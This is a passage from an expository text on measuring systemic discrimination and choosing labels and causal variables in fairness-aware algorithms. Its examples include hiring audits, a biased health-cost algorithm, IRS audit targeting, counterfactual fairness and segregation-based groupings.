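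The published article reports two such experiments, and the 2024 draft gives detailed figures for both. In the first, on race and work experience, the researchers applied for entry-level jobs at American automotive firms, because earlier research had found an unusually large racial gap in callbacks in that sector. Among applicants with no experience, employers called back 25.6% of those with distinctively white names and 13.2% of those with distinctively Black names. Among applicants with one previous job, the rates were 31% and 27%. Experience therefore helped applicants get callbacks, but employers who could have provided it discriminated most against Black applicants who had none.

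How much this affects later hiring depends on the number of local openings. In a survey, 107 hiring managers estimated that 55% of callbacks to inexperienced applicants lead to a job offer. At that rate, a white applicant has about a 14% chance of an offer from each application, and a Black applicant about 7%. The median number of local openings is eight. If the outcomes of applications are independent, about 70% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants who apply to all eight would get at least one offer. With fifty openings, nearly everyone in both groups would find a first job, and the gap in experience would almost disappear.

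Bohren and colleagues found that, in a market of median size, total discrimination in the second round of hiring was nearly double direct discrimination. The evidence for the callback gap among inexperienced applicants is firm. The estimate that about half of the total is systemic is less firm, because it relies on the managers' survey answers and on a model of how people look for work. The finding that experience narrows the racial gap is only weakly significant (p < 0.1).

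The second experiment concerned sex and recommendation letters. The researchers gave a language model identical résumés under male and female names and had it write letters for jobs in science and engineering. The letters differed in familiar ways: one man "independently spearheaded projects", while a woman "reliably developed and maintained software applications". Then 296 hiring managers rated candidates from three sets:

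- Set A had male names and letters written for men.
- Set B had female names and the same letters, with the names and pronouns changed.
- Set C had female names and letters written for women.

Managers rated set C 0.286 standard deviations lower than set A on the likelihood of hiring and 0.314 standard deviations lower on the expected wage. The difference between A and B, which measures direct discrimination, was small and statistically insignificant, so nearly all of the gap came from the letters. A conventional audit would have compared only A and B and found no discrimination.

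The researchers also scored the letters for language about ability, leadership, independence and being outstanding, which earlier studies had linked to the candidate's sex. Adjusting for these scores removed almost none of the gap. A designer who deleted a list of gendered words from the letters might therefore reduce the gap very little.

A language model wrote the letters, so the experiment shows how managers react to such differences but not how often human referees produce them. *Demographic Differences in Letters of Recommendation for Economics Ph.D. Students* (Hirtle and Kovner, 2024) examines real letters for more than 2,200 graduates. Letters for women and for Black or Hispanic candidates were weaker in some respects, letters for Asian candidates were less positive overall, and stronger letters led to better first jobs. Real candidates also differ in other ways, so this study cannot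 isolate referees' bias as cleanly as an experiment with identical résumés.

Researchers who have used the same framework elsewhere find that systemic discrimination accounts for most of some disparities, but not all. Bohren and colleagues cite one study that attributes three quarters of a racial disparity in home values to systemic discrimination, and another that finds that a racial gap in evictions is probably due to direct discrimination.

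### Whether decision-makers correct for past discrimination

If employers knew that discrimination had shaped a résumé, they could allow for it, and the baseline would matter less in practice. The December 2023 revision of an earlier working paper, Bohren, Hull and Imas (2022), tested this idea with different experiments from those in the published article. *Systemic Discrimination Iterated Audit* (Imas, 2023) describes one of them, in which 208 hiring managers rated fictitious résumés. Some of the résumés with Black names had less work experience, in line with the discrimination found in an earlier study of entry-level hiring. The managers knew about that study and how the difference in experience had arisen. They still rated these résumés about 0.2 standard deviations lower than those with white names, almost entirely because of the missing experience.

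Since every manager had this information, the experiment cannot show how much difference it made. A laboratory experiment in the same draft tested this. The researchers randomly assigned people to groups and biased the reports of their performance by group. Recommenders predicted each person's performance from the biased reports, and evaluators then made their own predictions from the recommenders' assessments. Both were paid for accuracy. When they knew about the bias and could see each person's group, the recommenders corrected for some of it, but the evaluators made no statistically significant correction. A hospital that warns doctors about biased records but leaves the scores unchanged should not count on the doctors to correct fully for the bias.

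### Circumstances, effort and the starting gate

Measuring how much discrimination each baseline implies cannot settle which baseline is fair. The economist John Roemer, in *Equality of Opportunity* (1998), observed that most people want society to equalise chances before a competition and hold individuals responsible for the results afterwards. They disagree about when the competition starts. Someone who thinks it starts at the job interview asks only whether the employer picks the best candidate, while someone who thinks it starts at birth also asks about the schools, clinics and neighbourhoods that made one candidate better qualified than another.

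Roemer divides the causes of success into circumstances, for which we should not hold a person responsible, and effort, for which we should. Parents' income, the quality of the local school and race are all circumstances. But circumstances also affect effort. Suppose pupils at a well-funded school study for a median of ten hours a week, while pupils at a poor school, many of whom have jobs, study for a median of six. Comparing hours would penalise pupils at the poor school for having to work.

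Roemer's solution is to group people with the same circumstances into types and to compare their ranks within each type. A pupil who studies for eight hours at the poor school may rank in the top fifth there. Roemer would say that this pupil has tried harder than one who studies for ten hours at the other school and ranks in the middle. Opportunities are equal when people at the same rank do equally well whatever their type. No policy is likely to achieve this at every rank, so Roemer proposes choosing the policy that does the most for the worst-off type at each rank, averaged over all the ranks:

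maximise the average over ranks r of [ the lowest outcome of any type at rank r ]

This differs from treating everyone as equal at birth, because it lets hard-working and idle people of the same type have different outcomes. It also requires a list of circumstances, which Roemer leaves to political debate. A longer list produces smaller types and attributes less of the difference in outcomes to effort, and a list that included every influence on a person's character would leave nobody responsible for anything.

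### Griggs v. Duke Power as a hard case

American courts faced the same question in a dispute over a power company's promotion rules. *Griggs v. Duke Power*, from the North Carolina History Project, recounts that Duke Power confined its Black employees in Draper, North Carolina, to the Labor department until Congress passed the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The company also required employees to have a high school diploma or pass intelligence tests to transfer to better jobs. This rule applied to everyone, but in 1960 only 12% of Black men in the state had finished high school, compared with 34% of white men. Willie Griggs and twelve other Black employees sued, but an appeals court held the rule lawful because the company had no discriminatory purpose.

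In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the employees. Neither the diploma nor the tests the company required measured the ability to do a particular job, and white workers hired before the rule were doing the jobs well without diplomas. Bohren and colleagues read the case as a change of baseline. On their reading, there was no discrimination between workers with the same education, but there was between workers who could do the job equally well, and all of it was systemic. According to EBSCO, Congress wrote the ruling into statute in 1991, although its present force is a separate legal question.

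The case would be harder if the diploma had predicted performance because graduates had learned to read technical manuals, and if North Carolina's segregated schools had taught fewer Black children to read them. The rule would then be acceptable if the baseline were present productivity, but seriously unjust if it were ability on starting school. Roemer treats the school as a circumstance, and a Black worker who left a poor school at sixteen may have made as much effort as a white graduate of a good one.

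The company still had reason not to put someone who could not read the manuals in charge of a boiler, since other people's safety depended on the job. But it could have offered the training that the schools had failed to provide, and then selected by ability. An early baseline suits decisions that build skills, such as admission to a training course, better than decisions in which other people rely on the skills a person already has. When a hospital allocates care, present need is usually the right baseline.

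### Whether the choice is arbitrary

Measuring discrimination requires choosing a baseline, and that choice can bias the result. An analyst who wants to find discrimination can keep moving the baseline back until it appears, so a sceptic might say the measurement proves nothing. But comparing people with the same record is also a choice of baseline, and a company that wants to find no discrimination has good reason to prefer it.

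The purpose of the study rules out many baselines. A clinic that wants to know whether to retrain its doctors needs Economist 1's comparison, while one that suspects a problem in the nurses' notes needs Economist 2's. Available data narrow the choice further, since few employers know what their applicants could do at eighteen. An analyst can also name the baseline before seeing the results and report results for more than one. If the gap appears only when the baseline is birth, readers can decide whether they accept that baseline.

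### Whether an early baseline blames the wrong people

Another objection is that an early baseline holds an employer responsible for wrongs that schools, landlords or other employers committed. The 2023 draft was open to this objection because it defined systemic discrimination as something that "the manager exhibits". The 2024 draft instead describes it as arising at the point of decision. That is more accurate, since the systemic part by definition comes from decisions made elsewhere. The car-parts firm that values experience may have treated every applicant alike while passing on the effects of another firm's bias.

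Measuring a gap at someone's decision doesn't mean blaming that person for it. Young similarly argued that people who take part in an unjust structure share a responsibility to help change it, even if they have done nothing for which they deserve blame or owe compensation. A decision-maker may also be well placed to act, because changing a later decision can change earlier ones. Bohren and colleagues point to a rule in France that chess teams must include a minimum number of women. Women's play improved across the country after the rule was introduced, presumably because clubs now had a reason to train them.

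The objection is stronger when it concerns cost. If a small employer has to hire less productive workers to offset the failures of the state's schools, it pays for something that taxpayers arguably owe. The hiring experiment suggests that it is often better to act earlier, at the first job, where direct discrimination was greatest. But a policy that reforms only entry-level hiring cannot help a thirty-year-old worker whom discrimination has already harmed.

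## Choosing what the algorithm predicts

A hospital that wants to allocate care by present need has to choose a label from the data it records, such as admissions, bills or diagnoses. These partly reflect what an institution did for the patient, so the label can make unequal treatment part of the objective even if the objective doesn't include race.

### An algorithm that predicted costs

Health systems used a widely adopted American algorithm with such a label to choose patients for care management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied its scores for patients of a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The sample included 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, all insured. The hospital automatically put forward anyone who scored above the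 97th percentile. For patients above the 55th, it sent their doctors background information and asked them to consider enrolling the patients.

The algorithm used one year's insurance claims data, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs, but not race. Its label was the patient's total medical spending in the next year. It predicted that spending about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients averaged $5,147 in spending and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059.

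But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. At any given score, Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

This is because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients. Among people with the same number of chronic illnesses, the difference was $1,801 per year. Black patients had less inpatient surgery and specialist care, but more emergency care and dialysis. The study could not determine why. Some patients may have struggled to reach a clinic or to get time off work, some may have distrusted doctors, and some doctors may have treated Black patients differently.

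Suppose a hospital spends $2,000 a year per illness on white patients and $1,600 on Black patients. A perfect cost prediction of $8,000 then means four illnesses for a white patient and five for a Black patient. If the cutoff is $8,000, a Black patient with four illnesses misses it. Making the cost predictions more accurate would not help, because they are already correct.

To measure the effect on selection, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated closing the gap in health. They replaced healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The Black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This shows how large the gap was, but not whom a better model would select, because the simulation used known illnesses that a real model would have to predict, and it never replaced a white patient with a sicker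 white patient from below the cutoff.

### What happened when the label changed

The researchers then trained three new models that differed only in the label. One predicted total cost, another avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third the number of chronic illnesses that would flare up during the year. The table describes the 3% of patients with the highest scores under each model.

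| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic illnesses | Black share of those selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model was best at predicting the outcome it was trained on, but all three did reasonably well on every measure. A company that compared only these measures could therefore have defended any of the labels. The racial make-up of the selected group varied far more, with almost twice as many Black patients under the illness label as under the cost label.

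Doctors did little to correct the original scores. The patients who joined the programme were 19.2% Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made the group 18.3% Black, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance. Choosing those with the most predicted illnesses at each score level would have raised the share to 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 of its own patient records and confirmed the problem. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. The researchers suggested keeping the sample, the features and the training process but replacing the label with an index of predicted health and cost. With the new label, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758. The manufacturer and the researchers planned to improve later versions further. These results describe one product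 and patients from more than a decade ago, so they are better evidence of how label bias works than of how hospitals score patients today.

### Choosing which unpaid taxes to look for

In the health case, the label was a poor measure of the construct. American tax audits show that a racial gap can also arise from a label an agency could measure correctly, because the agency chooses to look for one kind of error more than another.

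The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does not record taxpayers' race, so in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2025) estimated it from names and neighbourhoods. They found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, a range that reflects their uncertainty about which taxpayers are Black. A July 2024 manuscript of the article (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) gives more detailed figures, mainly for the 2014 tax year.

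Most of the gap arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which supports workers on low and moderate incomes. The credit is refundable, so the government pays out any part of it that exceeds the tax a person owes. The IRS audited about 3.00% of Black claimants and 1.04% of other claimants. It audited Black claimants more often than other claimants at every level of underpayment, so larger underpayments do not explain the difference.

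To find the cause, the researchers needed to know what audits would have found on returns that the IRS normally ignores. They got this information from a random sample of returns that the agency also audits, almost line by line. They used the sample to simulate auditing 1.45% of claimants, the actual rate, under different targets. Some simulations ranked claimants by the true amounts auditors had found, and others by a model's predictions.

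| How claimants are ranked for audit | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Predicted overclaiming of refundable credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| True overclaiming of refundable credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Predicted total underpayment | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| True total underpayment | 0.74% | 1.63% |

The gap changes direction when the target changes, even in the rows based on true amounts, which contain no prediction errors. The IRS designed its main selection program for EITC claims to detect overclaimed credits, and the simulation with that target came close to the agency's actual results.

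Different targets lead to audits of different people. The largest underpayments usually come from people with substantial business income who report so little of it that they appear to qualify for the credit. Non-Black claimants were about four times as likely as Black claimants to be in the top 1% for unreported business income. Overclaimed credits more often involve children. Auditors removed a dependent from 26.6% of Black claimants' returns and 16.3% of other claimants' returns. One likely reason is that Black Americans have a lower marriage rate, and the rules stop people from claiming an unmarried partner's child, even if they live with the partner and help to support the child. Choosing to look for breaches of this rule therefore leads to more audits of Black taxpayers, even though the rule never mentions race.

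Prediction errors appear to have added to the gap. Ranking people by true overclaims gives a gap of 1.08 percentage points, compared with 1.96 under the IRS's own selection. The IRS uses birth records to check claims for children, and these records lack the father's details more often when the taxpayer is Black.

One reason to look for overclaimed credits is that the federal budget office has identified these credits as prone to improper payments. Another is that the audits are cheap, because the IRS can do most of them by post. Auditing an EITC return with substantial business income costs the agency about $370, compared with $23 for other EITC returns. However, returns chosen by predicted total underpayment yielded an average of $10,164 in corrections, compared with $5,952 for those chosen by predicted overclaims. Elzayn and colleagues calculated that the extra underpayment detected would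 exceed the extra cost of the audits. The IRS would still need more experienced auditors, so it would probably have to audit fewer EITC claimants in the short term.

### How the tax agency responded

In a letter to the Senate, the IRS (2023) accepted the general findings, which its own research had confirmed. It promised fewer postal audits of refundable credits and said it had changed how its risk scores used information about where children live.

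*The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration, found that the IRS division responsible for most EITC audits started 86,521 of them in fiscal 2024, down 53% from the year before. The IRS had also introduced a new scoring model and begun a pilot to test the researchers' idea, selecting EITC returns by their business expenses. But it had not set measurable goals for reducing the racial gap.

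Cutting the number of audits reduces the harm but doesn't correct how the IRS selects claimants. If the IRS halved EITC audits evenly across both groups, it would audit 1.50% of Black claimants and 0.52% of others. The gap would shrink from 1.96 to 0.98 percentage points, but Black claimants would still be 2.9 times as likely to be audited.

GAO's *Tax Enforcement* (2024), a report by Congress's auditors, identified another problem with the IRS's records. When a taxpayer doesn't answer the IRS's letters, the agency closes the audit and counts it as a successful correction. According to IRS officials, Black taxpayers are less likely to respond. Because the agency uses past results to plan new audits, it may select people who don't answer letters instead of people who owe money.

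The pressure to look for overclaimed credits has since grown. *IRS improper payments on tax credits increased last year* (Cohn, 2026) reported that the improper payment rate for refundable credits rose from 21.9% in 2024 to 26.5% in 2025. In a letter published by the Senate Finance Committee (2026), ten senators pointed out that the IRS had lost 26% of its revenue agents, who audit large businesses and wealthy taxpayers. They doubted that the IRS could keep its promise to reduce the disparity. *IRS tax audits hit the richest — and the poorest* (Hood, 2026) reported that audits still focused overwhelmingly on the richest and poorest taxpayers.

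### Arrest as a label for crime

Courts want to know whether a defendant will commit another crime, but tools that predict reoffending usually learn from arrests. Arrests depend on where police look as well as on what people do, and no available record avoids this problem. Convictions begin with arrests, so bias in who gets arrested affects them too. Surveys of victims include crimes that the police never hear about, but they rarely identify the offender. Police also cannot investigate a random sample of residents the way the IRS audits a random sample of returns. Arrests for violent crime may depend less on patrols because victims often call the police, although many do not. A designer can still choose a narrower label and test how much bias it would take to change the conclusions, as Fogliato and colleagues did.

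### A procedure for choosing the label

Designers can look for these problems before building a model. The steps below use the earlier example of the hospital with 300 places in its extra-care programme.

1. Name the construct. "Need for care" could mean being ill now, being likely to get worse, or being likely to benefit from the programme. Health systems often assume that the sickest patients benefit most, but extra appointments may do little for someone whose illness no longer responds to treatment.
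2. List the institutions that stand between the construct and the record. For illness to appear as a cost, a clinic has to offer an appointment, a doctor has to order treatment and an insurer has to pay for it. For illness to appear as a diagnosis, a clinic has to see the patient and a doctor has to recognise the condition.
3. Ask whether each institution acts differently by race, and look for evidence. The most useful comparison is between people who are alike on the construct, such as Black and white patients with the same illnesses. If their costs differ, cost is a poor label for need.
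4. Train a model on each candidate label, set the thresholds so that each selects 300 patients, and compare the groups selected. The hospital should check how ill these patients are as well as their race.
5. Choose the label that follows the construct most closely, and write down what the choice gives up. In the health study, the illness label found 41% more of the active chronic illnesses than the cost label but 27% less of the spending.

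Obermeyer and colleagues express the racial part of the fourth step as a test. Let S be the score from a model trained on one label and S′ the score from a model trained on another. The test compares

P(A = Black | S > t) with P(A = Black | S′ > t′)

A large difference shows that the choice of label matters, but not which label is better. If a hospital picked a label just because it selected the most Black patients, it would be deciding the answer in advance. A hospital needs evidence about health to justify its choice.

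Evidence about health can also reveal a bad label in a system that is already running. Let Y be the label, and let H be a measure of illness that the designers did not use as the label. In the health study, the pattern at high scores was

average Y at score s: about the same for Black and white patients

average H at score s: higher for Black patients

An audit that checks only the label will miss this failure, so the hospital also needs to collect at least one separate measure of the construct, such as blood pressure readings or blood tests.

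IRS officials told the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration that people with similar levels of noncompliance should face a similar risk of audit, whatever their demographic group. Before the IRS can choose a label that fits this principle, it has to decide whether to measure noncompliance by total underpayment or by overclaimed credits. Two people who underpay by the same total may have overclaimed very different amounts in credits.

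### When the better label is also biased

Obermeyer and colleagues concluded that label biases are fixable without new statistical techniques. That was reasonable for their hospital, whose records already included diagnoses and test results. It is harder to apply to taxation, where the alternative target requires more expensive audits, and harder still to apply to crime.

Even in medicine, the better label depends on access to care. A patient has no diabetes on record until someone tests for it. Black patients in the study made fewer outpatient visits than white patients, 4.31 a year compared with 4.94, although they had more recorded illnesses. More of their illness may therefore have gone unrecorded. If so, the true difference in health at a given score was larger than the study could measure.

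As with the patients whose hospital closed, checking the scores against the records would not expose this, because undiagnosed illness is missing from both. Routine blood tests would help only for patients who had them.

A hospital could borrow the tax agency's method and offer a full examination to a random sample of the people it serves, including those who never visit. Comparing the results with each candidate label would show which label misses the most illness, and in which group. Without these examinations, the hospital would have to estimate how much illness its records miss. But people who distrust doctors may decline the examination, so the sample could still leave out some patients whose illnesses the records miss.

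## Representing race, places and institutions as variables

A model can use only the facts that its designer turns into variables. Even with a good label, the designer has to decide whether to include people's race, where they live, and what their schools and clinics are like. Some researchers treat race as a cause and ask how a decision would change if a person's race were different. Others form groups from patterns of segregation they find in the data. A third group measures conditions in places and institutions, such as school funding.

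### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a prediction fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. To find out what would have happened, they need a causal model. It contains observed variables, such as race (A) and other features (X), and background variables (U), which nothing else in the model causes. It also contains an equation for each observed variable that shows how it depends on the others. If Ŷ(A←a′) is the prediction a person would get with race a′, the criterion is

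P(Ŷ(A←a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

Both sides concern the same person, with the same background. Everything that race affects may change along with race.

One of their examples is a car insurer. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars but are no more aggressive than anyone else. To put numbers on this, suppose a driver's liking for red is X = U + A, where U is aggression and A is 1 for members of this group and 0 for other drivers. The calculation has three steps:

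1. Work out the background. A driver in the group with X = 3 must have U = 2.
2. Change the driver's race by setting A to 0.
3. Recalculate whatever depends on race. X falls to 2, while U is still 2.

An insurer that sets prices by X would charge this driver less if the driver's race were different, so its prices fail the test. If it used X − A instead, it would charge only for aggression and pass. It needs to know drivers' race to calculate X − A, so deleting race from the data would make the prices less fair.

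Kusner and colleagues also tried the method on a survey of 21,790 American law students, predicting first-year grades from admissions test scores and earlier grades. They assumed that race and sex influence all of these, so they could not use any observed feature directly. Instead they estimated an unobserved variable, knowledge, that was independent of race and sex. The typical prediction error rose from 0.873 with every feature to 0.929 with knowledge alone. Keeping the test scores while dropping race and sex gave an error of 0.894, but those predictions failed the fairness test.

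The criterion applies even to the effects of much earlier discrimination. Under it, if employers' prejudice makes members of one group more likely to default on loans, a lender may not use even perfect knowledge of who will default. The criterion is close to the baseline that treats everyone as equal at birth, and it is just as unsuitable for medicine, because patients need treatment whatever made them ill.

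It also depends on equations that Kusner and colleagues describe as generally unfalsifiable, even with experiments on every variable. Suppose a lender ranks the applicants within each racial group and approves the top half of each. In one causal model, all applicants would have had the same rank in the other group, so race affects no one's result. In another, their ranks would have been reversed, so everyone the lender approved would have been refused. Nobody can observe the same applicant in both groups, so both models fit any data the lender could collect.

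The lender's case also helps with a dispute over whether counterfactual fairness adds anything to demographic parity. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that the two are basically equivalent, because any algorithm that satisfies counterfactual fairness also satisfies demographic parity, and any algorithm that satisfies demographic parity can be trivially modified to satisfy counterfactual fairness. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, replies that any predictor that satisfies parity while ignoring causal assumptions is counterfactually unfair under some causal model that fits the data. The lender's case supports Silva, but it also shows that what counterfactual fairness adds to parity comes entirely from the designer's assumptions.

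### Choosing which effects of race to block

A designer may want to block some effects of race and allow others. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, illustrate this with a college. In their causal graph, race (A) affects educational opportunities (E), which affect both academic preparation (M) and test scores (T). The college bases its decision (D) on test scores and possibly race:

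A → E → M → T → D

E → T → D

A → D

Opportunities can affect scores without affecting preparation, for example when pupils at richer schools get coaching for the test. Path-specific fairness requires that changing a person's race along chosen paths, and nowhere else, make no difference to the average decision:

average of D(Π, a′) given W = average of D given W

Here Π is the set of paths to block, D(Π, a′) is the decision after changing race to a′ along those paths, and W is the set of facts the college uses to compare applicants.

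Suppose opportunities E are 8 for group a and 4 for group b, preparation is M = 5E + U, and the test score is T = M + 2E, where 2E is the effect of coaching. An applicant from group b with U = 30 has preparation 50 and score 58. Changing race only along the coaching path leaves preparation at 50 and raises the score to 50 + 16 = 66. Changing it along every path raises preparation to 70 and the score to 86. With a cutoff of 60, the college rejects an applicant it would have admitted if group b had the same coaching as group a, so the decision violates path-specific fairness.

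Whether the college should also block the path through preparation is again a question of which baseline to use. The college compares people by their present ability if it allows that path, and as they were before their schools taught them unequally if it blocks it.

### The objection that race is not a separate cause

Both criteria assume that a person's race is distinct from its effects. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) deny this in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*. They argue against modularity, the assumption that one can change any causal link in a graph without changing the others.

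Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's main example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, where 44% of male applicants but only 35% of female applicants got in. The gap arose because women applied more often to competitive departments, and it vanished within departments. The usual causal graph has arrows from sex to choice of department, from department to admission, and from sex to admission. Analysts then calculate the effect of sex with department held fixed. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object that this treats sex as something that would stay the same whatever subjects men and women chose. In their view, the idea that mathematics is a male subject is part of what sex means in our society.

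They illustrate the point with religion. One could draw an arrow from being Catholic to attending Sunday Mass, and then replace Mass with a Saturday service at a synagogue. A single Catholic could make this change and remain Catholic, but if all Catholics did, Catholicism would no longer be the same religion. Mass is partly constitutive of Catholicism, meaning that it helps make the religion what it is, much as hydrogen and oxygen atoms make up water without causing it.

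Kohler-Hausmann raised the same objection about race in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, which argues that the practical impossibility of changing someone's race is not the main problem. The objection matters especially for institutional racism. If part of being Black in an American city is facing segregated schools and underfunded clinics, then a counterfactual that changes a patient's race but not their district leaves out much of what the designer wanted to study.

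Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, ask what race would have to be for counterfactual fairness to make sense. They distinguish three views:

- Race is a biological trait. This fits the graph, but it is scientifically outdated, although it lay behind some medical formulas that adjusted results by race.
- Races do not exist. Then there is nothing to change.
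- Societies create races through history, law and power. Then race has no meaning apart from those relations, and changing it for one person at a time makes little sense.

Kusner and colleagues anticipated part of this. They think it is counterproductive to deny that race can be a cause, because a change of race can be shorthand for many more specific changes. Some of these changes can be made in practice, such as putting a different name on a job application. Kasirzadeh and Smart answer that people do not agree on what they perceive as race either, so designers must first say what they take race to be.

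It is also difficult to decide which facts to hold fixed when imagining someone as a different race. Kasirzadeh and Smart discuss the claim that Nora would not have been denied admission if she had not been Latina. The non-Latina Nora might have the same school and parents' income, or she might have what a typical white applicant has, and whether the claim is true could depend on which version is meant. Kasirzadeh and Smart want designers to state their view of race, whom they consulted about it, and why they held certain facts fixed.

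### How far the replies succeed

One reply draws on experiments in which researchers send employers identical résumés under different names. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, points out that these experiments change a signal of race, not race itself, so researchers can show that employers discriminate without settling what race is. But Weinberger sets aside redlining, in which lenders refuse to lend in whole districts, and broader patterns that cannot be explained solely by someone detecting a person's race. These make up much of institutional racism.

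*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) offers a more general reply, using the example of a bird that is trained to peck at red things and pecks at a crimson object. We can explain this by the object being crimson or, more simply, by it being red, but drawing an arrow from red to crimson would be a mistake because the two belong in separate models at different levels of detail. In the same way, race can summarise a person's appearance, ancestry and social position, and changing race then means changing some of these. It no longer matters that nobody can change race without changing its constituents, just as nobody can change an object from red to blue without changing its shade.

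This answers the charge that the idea is incoherent, but only if a condition called causal consistency holds, which requires different ways of making the same high-level change to have the same effect, or nearly the same. The bird meets the condition if it pecks at every shade of red and no shade of blue. A hospital may well not meet it, because changing the name on a Black patient's file, moving the patient to a district with an open clinic, and giving the patient's family the wealth of a typical white family would probably have quite different effects on treatment. "The effect of race" then has no single value until someone specifies the change. Mossé and colleagues also confine their account to direct discrimination.

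*Which Effect of Race?* (2026) traces the disagreement to a premise that both sides share, that a causal effect must be a comparison with all else equal. In *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept empirical tests but maintain that they need a theory of what race is and another of what fair treatment requires. A designer can avoid much of the trouble by asking a specific question, such as whether a doctor would treat the same file differently under another name, or what a patient's records would contain if the local clinic had stayed open. The question of what would have happened if the patient were white is not clear enough.

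### What causal criteria do to decisions

Even a designer who accepts the causal graph may not want to impose these criteria on decisions. Nilforoshan and colleagues simulated 100,000 college applicants, in which one group had fewer educational opportunities and so, on average, less preparation and lower scores. They supposed that a college wants its students to graduate and also values diversity:

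value of admitting an applicant = chance of graduating + λ if the applicant belongs to the underrepresented group

The number λ is the weight the college puts on diversity. The researchers found that, for each causal criterion, another policy with the same number of places would have produced more graduates and more diversity than the best policy that satisfied the criterion, so no college that values both would prefer the causally fair policy.

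Counterfactual fairness required the college to admit everyone with the same probability, whatever their score or race. If the effect of race varies from person to person, the applicant with the highest chance of admission could have had any score as a member of the other group. Fairness requires this applicant's chance to equal the average chance over all those possible scores. Since no one has a higher chance than this applicant, the average can equal it only if everyone in the other group has that same chance. Applying the rule in the other direction shows that everyone in the applicant's own group must have it too.

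Counterfactual fairness does not always lead to a lottery. In the example with opportunities of 8 and 4, a change of race shifts every score by exactly 28 points, so the college could satisfy it with a cutoff 28 points lower for group b. Nilforoshan and colleagues think such uniform effects are rare. When the effects vary, adding a feature that race does not affect, such as age, helps little, because the college could then select by age but still not by test score.

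They also proved that, for almost every distribution of applicants, another policy beats those that satisfy most of these criteria, including equalised odds in its ordinary, non-causal form. The proof assumes that decision-makers differ only in how much they value diversity. Someone who thinks it wrong to reward any advantage that comes from racism might accept a policy that produces fewer graduates in order to avoid doing so. But a lottery also ignores disadvantage, so it is hard to defend as a remedy. A college could use the graph to measure how much coaching contributes to a gap, and then choose its policy by the results it wants.

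### Inferring groups from segregation

Every method so far needs a column for race, which creates a dilemma that Benthall and Haynes (2019) describe in *Racial categories in machine learning*. A system that ignores race will reproduce racial inequality, because institutions have already distributed wealth, housing and schooling by race. But if the system uses official racial categories, it reifies them. It treats categories created by politics as natural facts about people, which helps keep those categories in place.

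Racial categories have changed over time. The American census counted "mulattoes" in 1870 and added "quadroons" in 1890. By 1930 it classed anyone with any African ancestry as Negro, and since 2000 people have been able to choose more than one race. In 1923, the Supreme Court refused citizenship to an Indian man, holding that he was Caucasian but not white. ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS relied on racial classifications made by a county sheriff's office. Benthall and Haynes want such data to record who classified each person, when, and in what circumstances.

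They argue that segregation keeps racial categories alive. People classify one another by race, institutions sort them into different districts and schools, the districts offer different chances, and the resulting inequality makes the categories seem real. The usual measure of segregation is the dissimilarity index:

D = ½ × Σ |wᵢ/W − bᵢ/B|

Here wᵢ and bᵢ are the numbers of white and Black residents in district i, and W and B are the totals for the city. In the earlier example, 900 of the 1,000 people in one group live in the north and 900 of the 1,000 in the other live in the south, so D is ½ × (0.8 + 0.8) = 0.8. The index runs from 0, when both groups are distributed the same way across districts, to 1, when they share no district.

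This calculation still needs racial categories, so Benthall and Haynes propose deriving groups from differences between districts. They would collect facts about each resident's appearance, class and ancestry, and add them up by district. They would then use principal component analysis to find the combination of features that varies most between districts. Each resident would get a score on this combination, and a cutoff would divide residents into groups. A designer could then use those groups in a fairness constraint instead of race.

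For example, suppose 10% of people in the north have dark skin and 20% have low incomes, compared with 80% and 70% in the south. In both districts, half the residents have a grandparent born abroad. The technique gives a weight of about 0.81 to dark skin, 0.58 to low income and 0 to having a grandparent born abroad. With a cutoff of 0.5, the disadvantaged group includes everyone who has dark skin or a low income. With a cutoff of 0.7, it includes everyone with dark skin, and with a cutoff of 1, only people with both. The designer has avoided the official categories but still decides who is in the group by choosing the cutoff.

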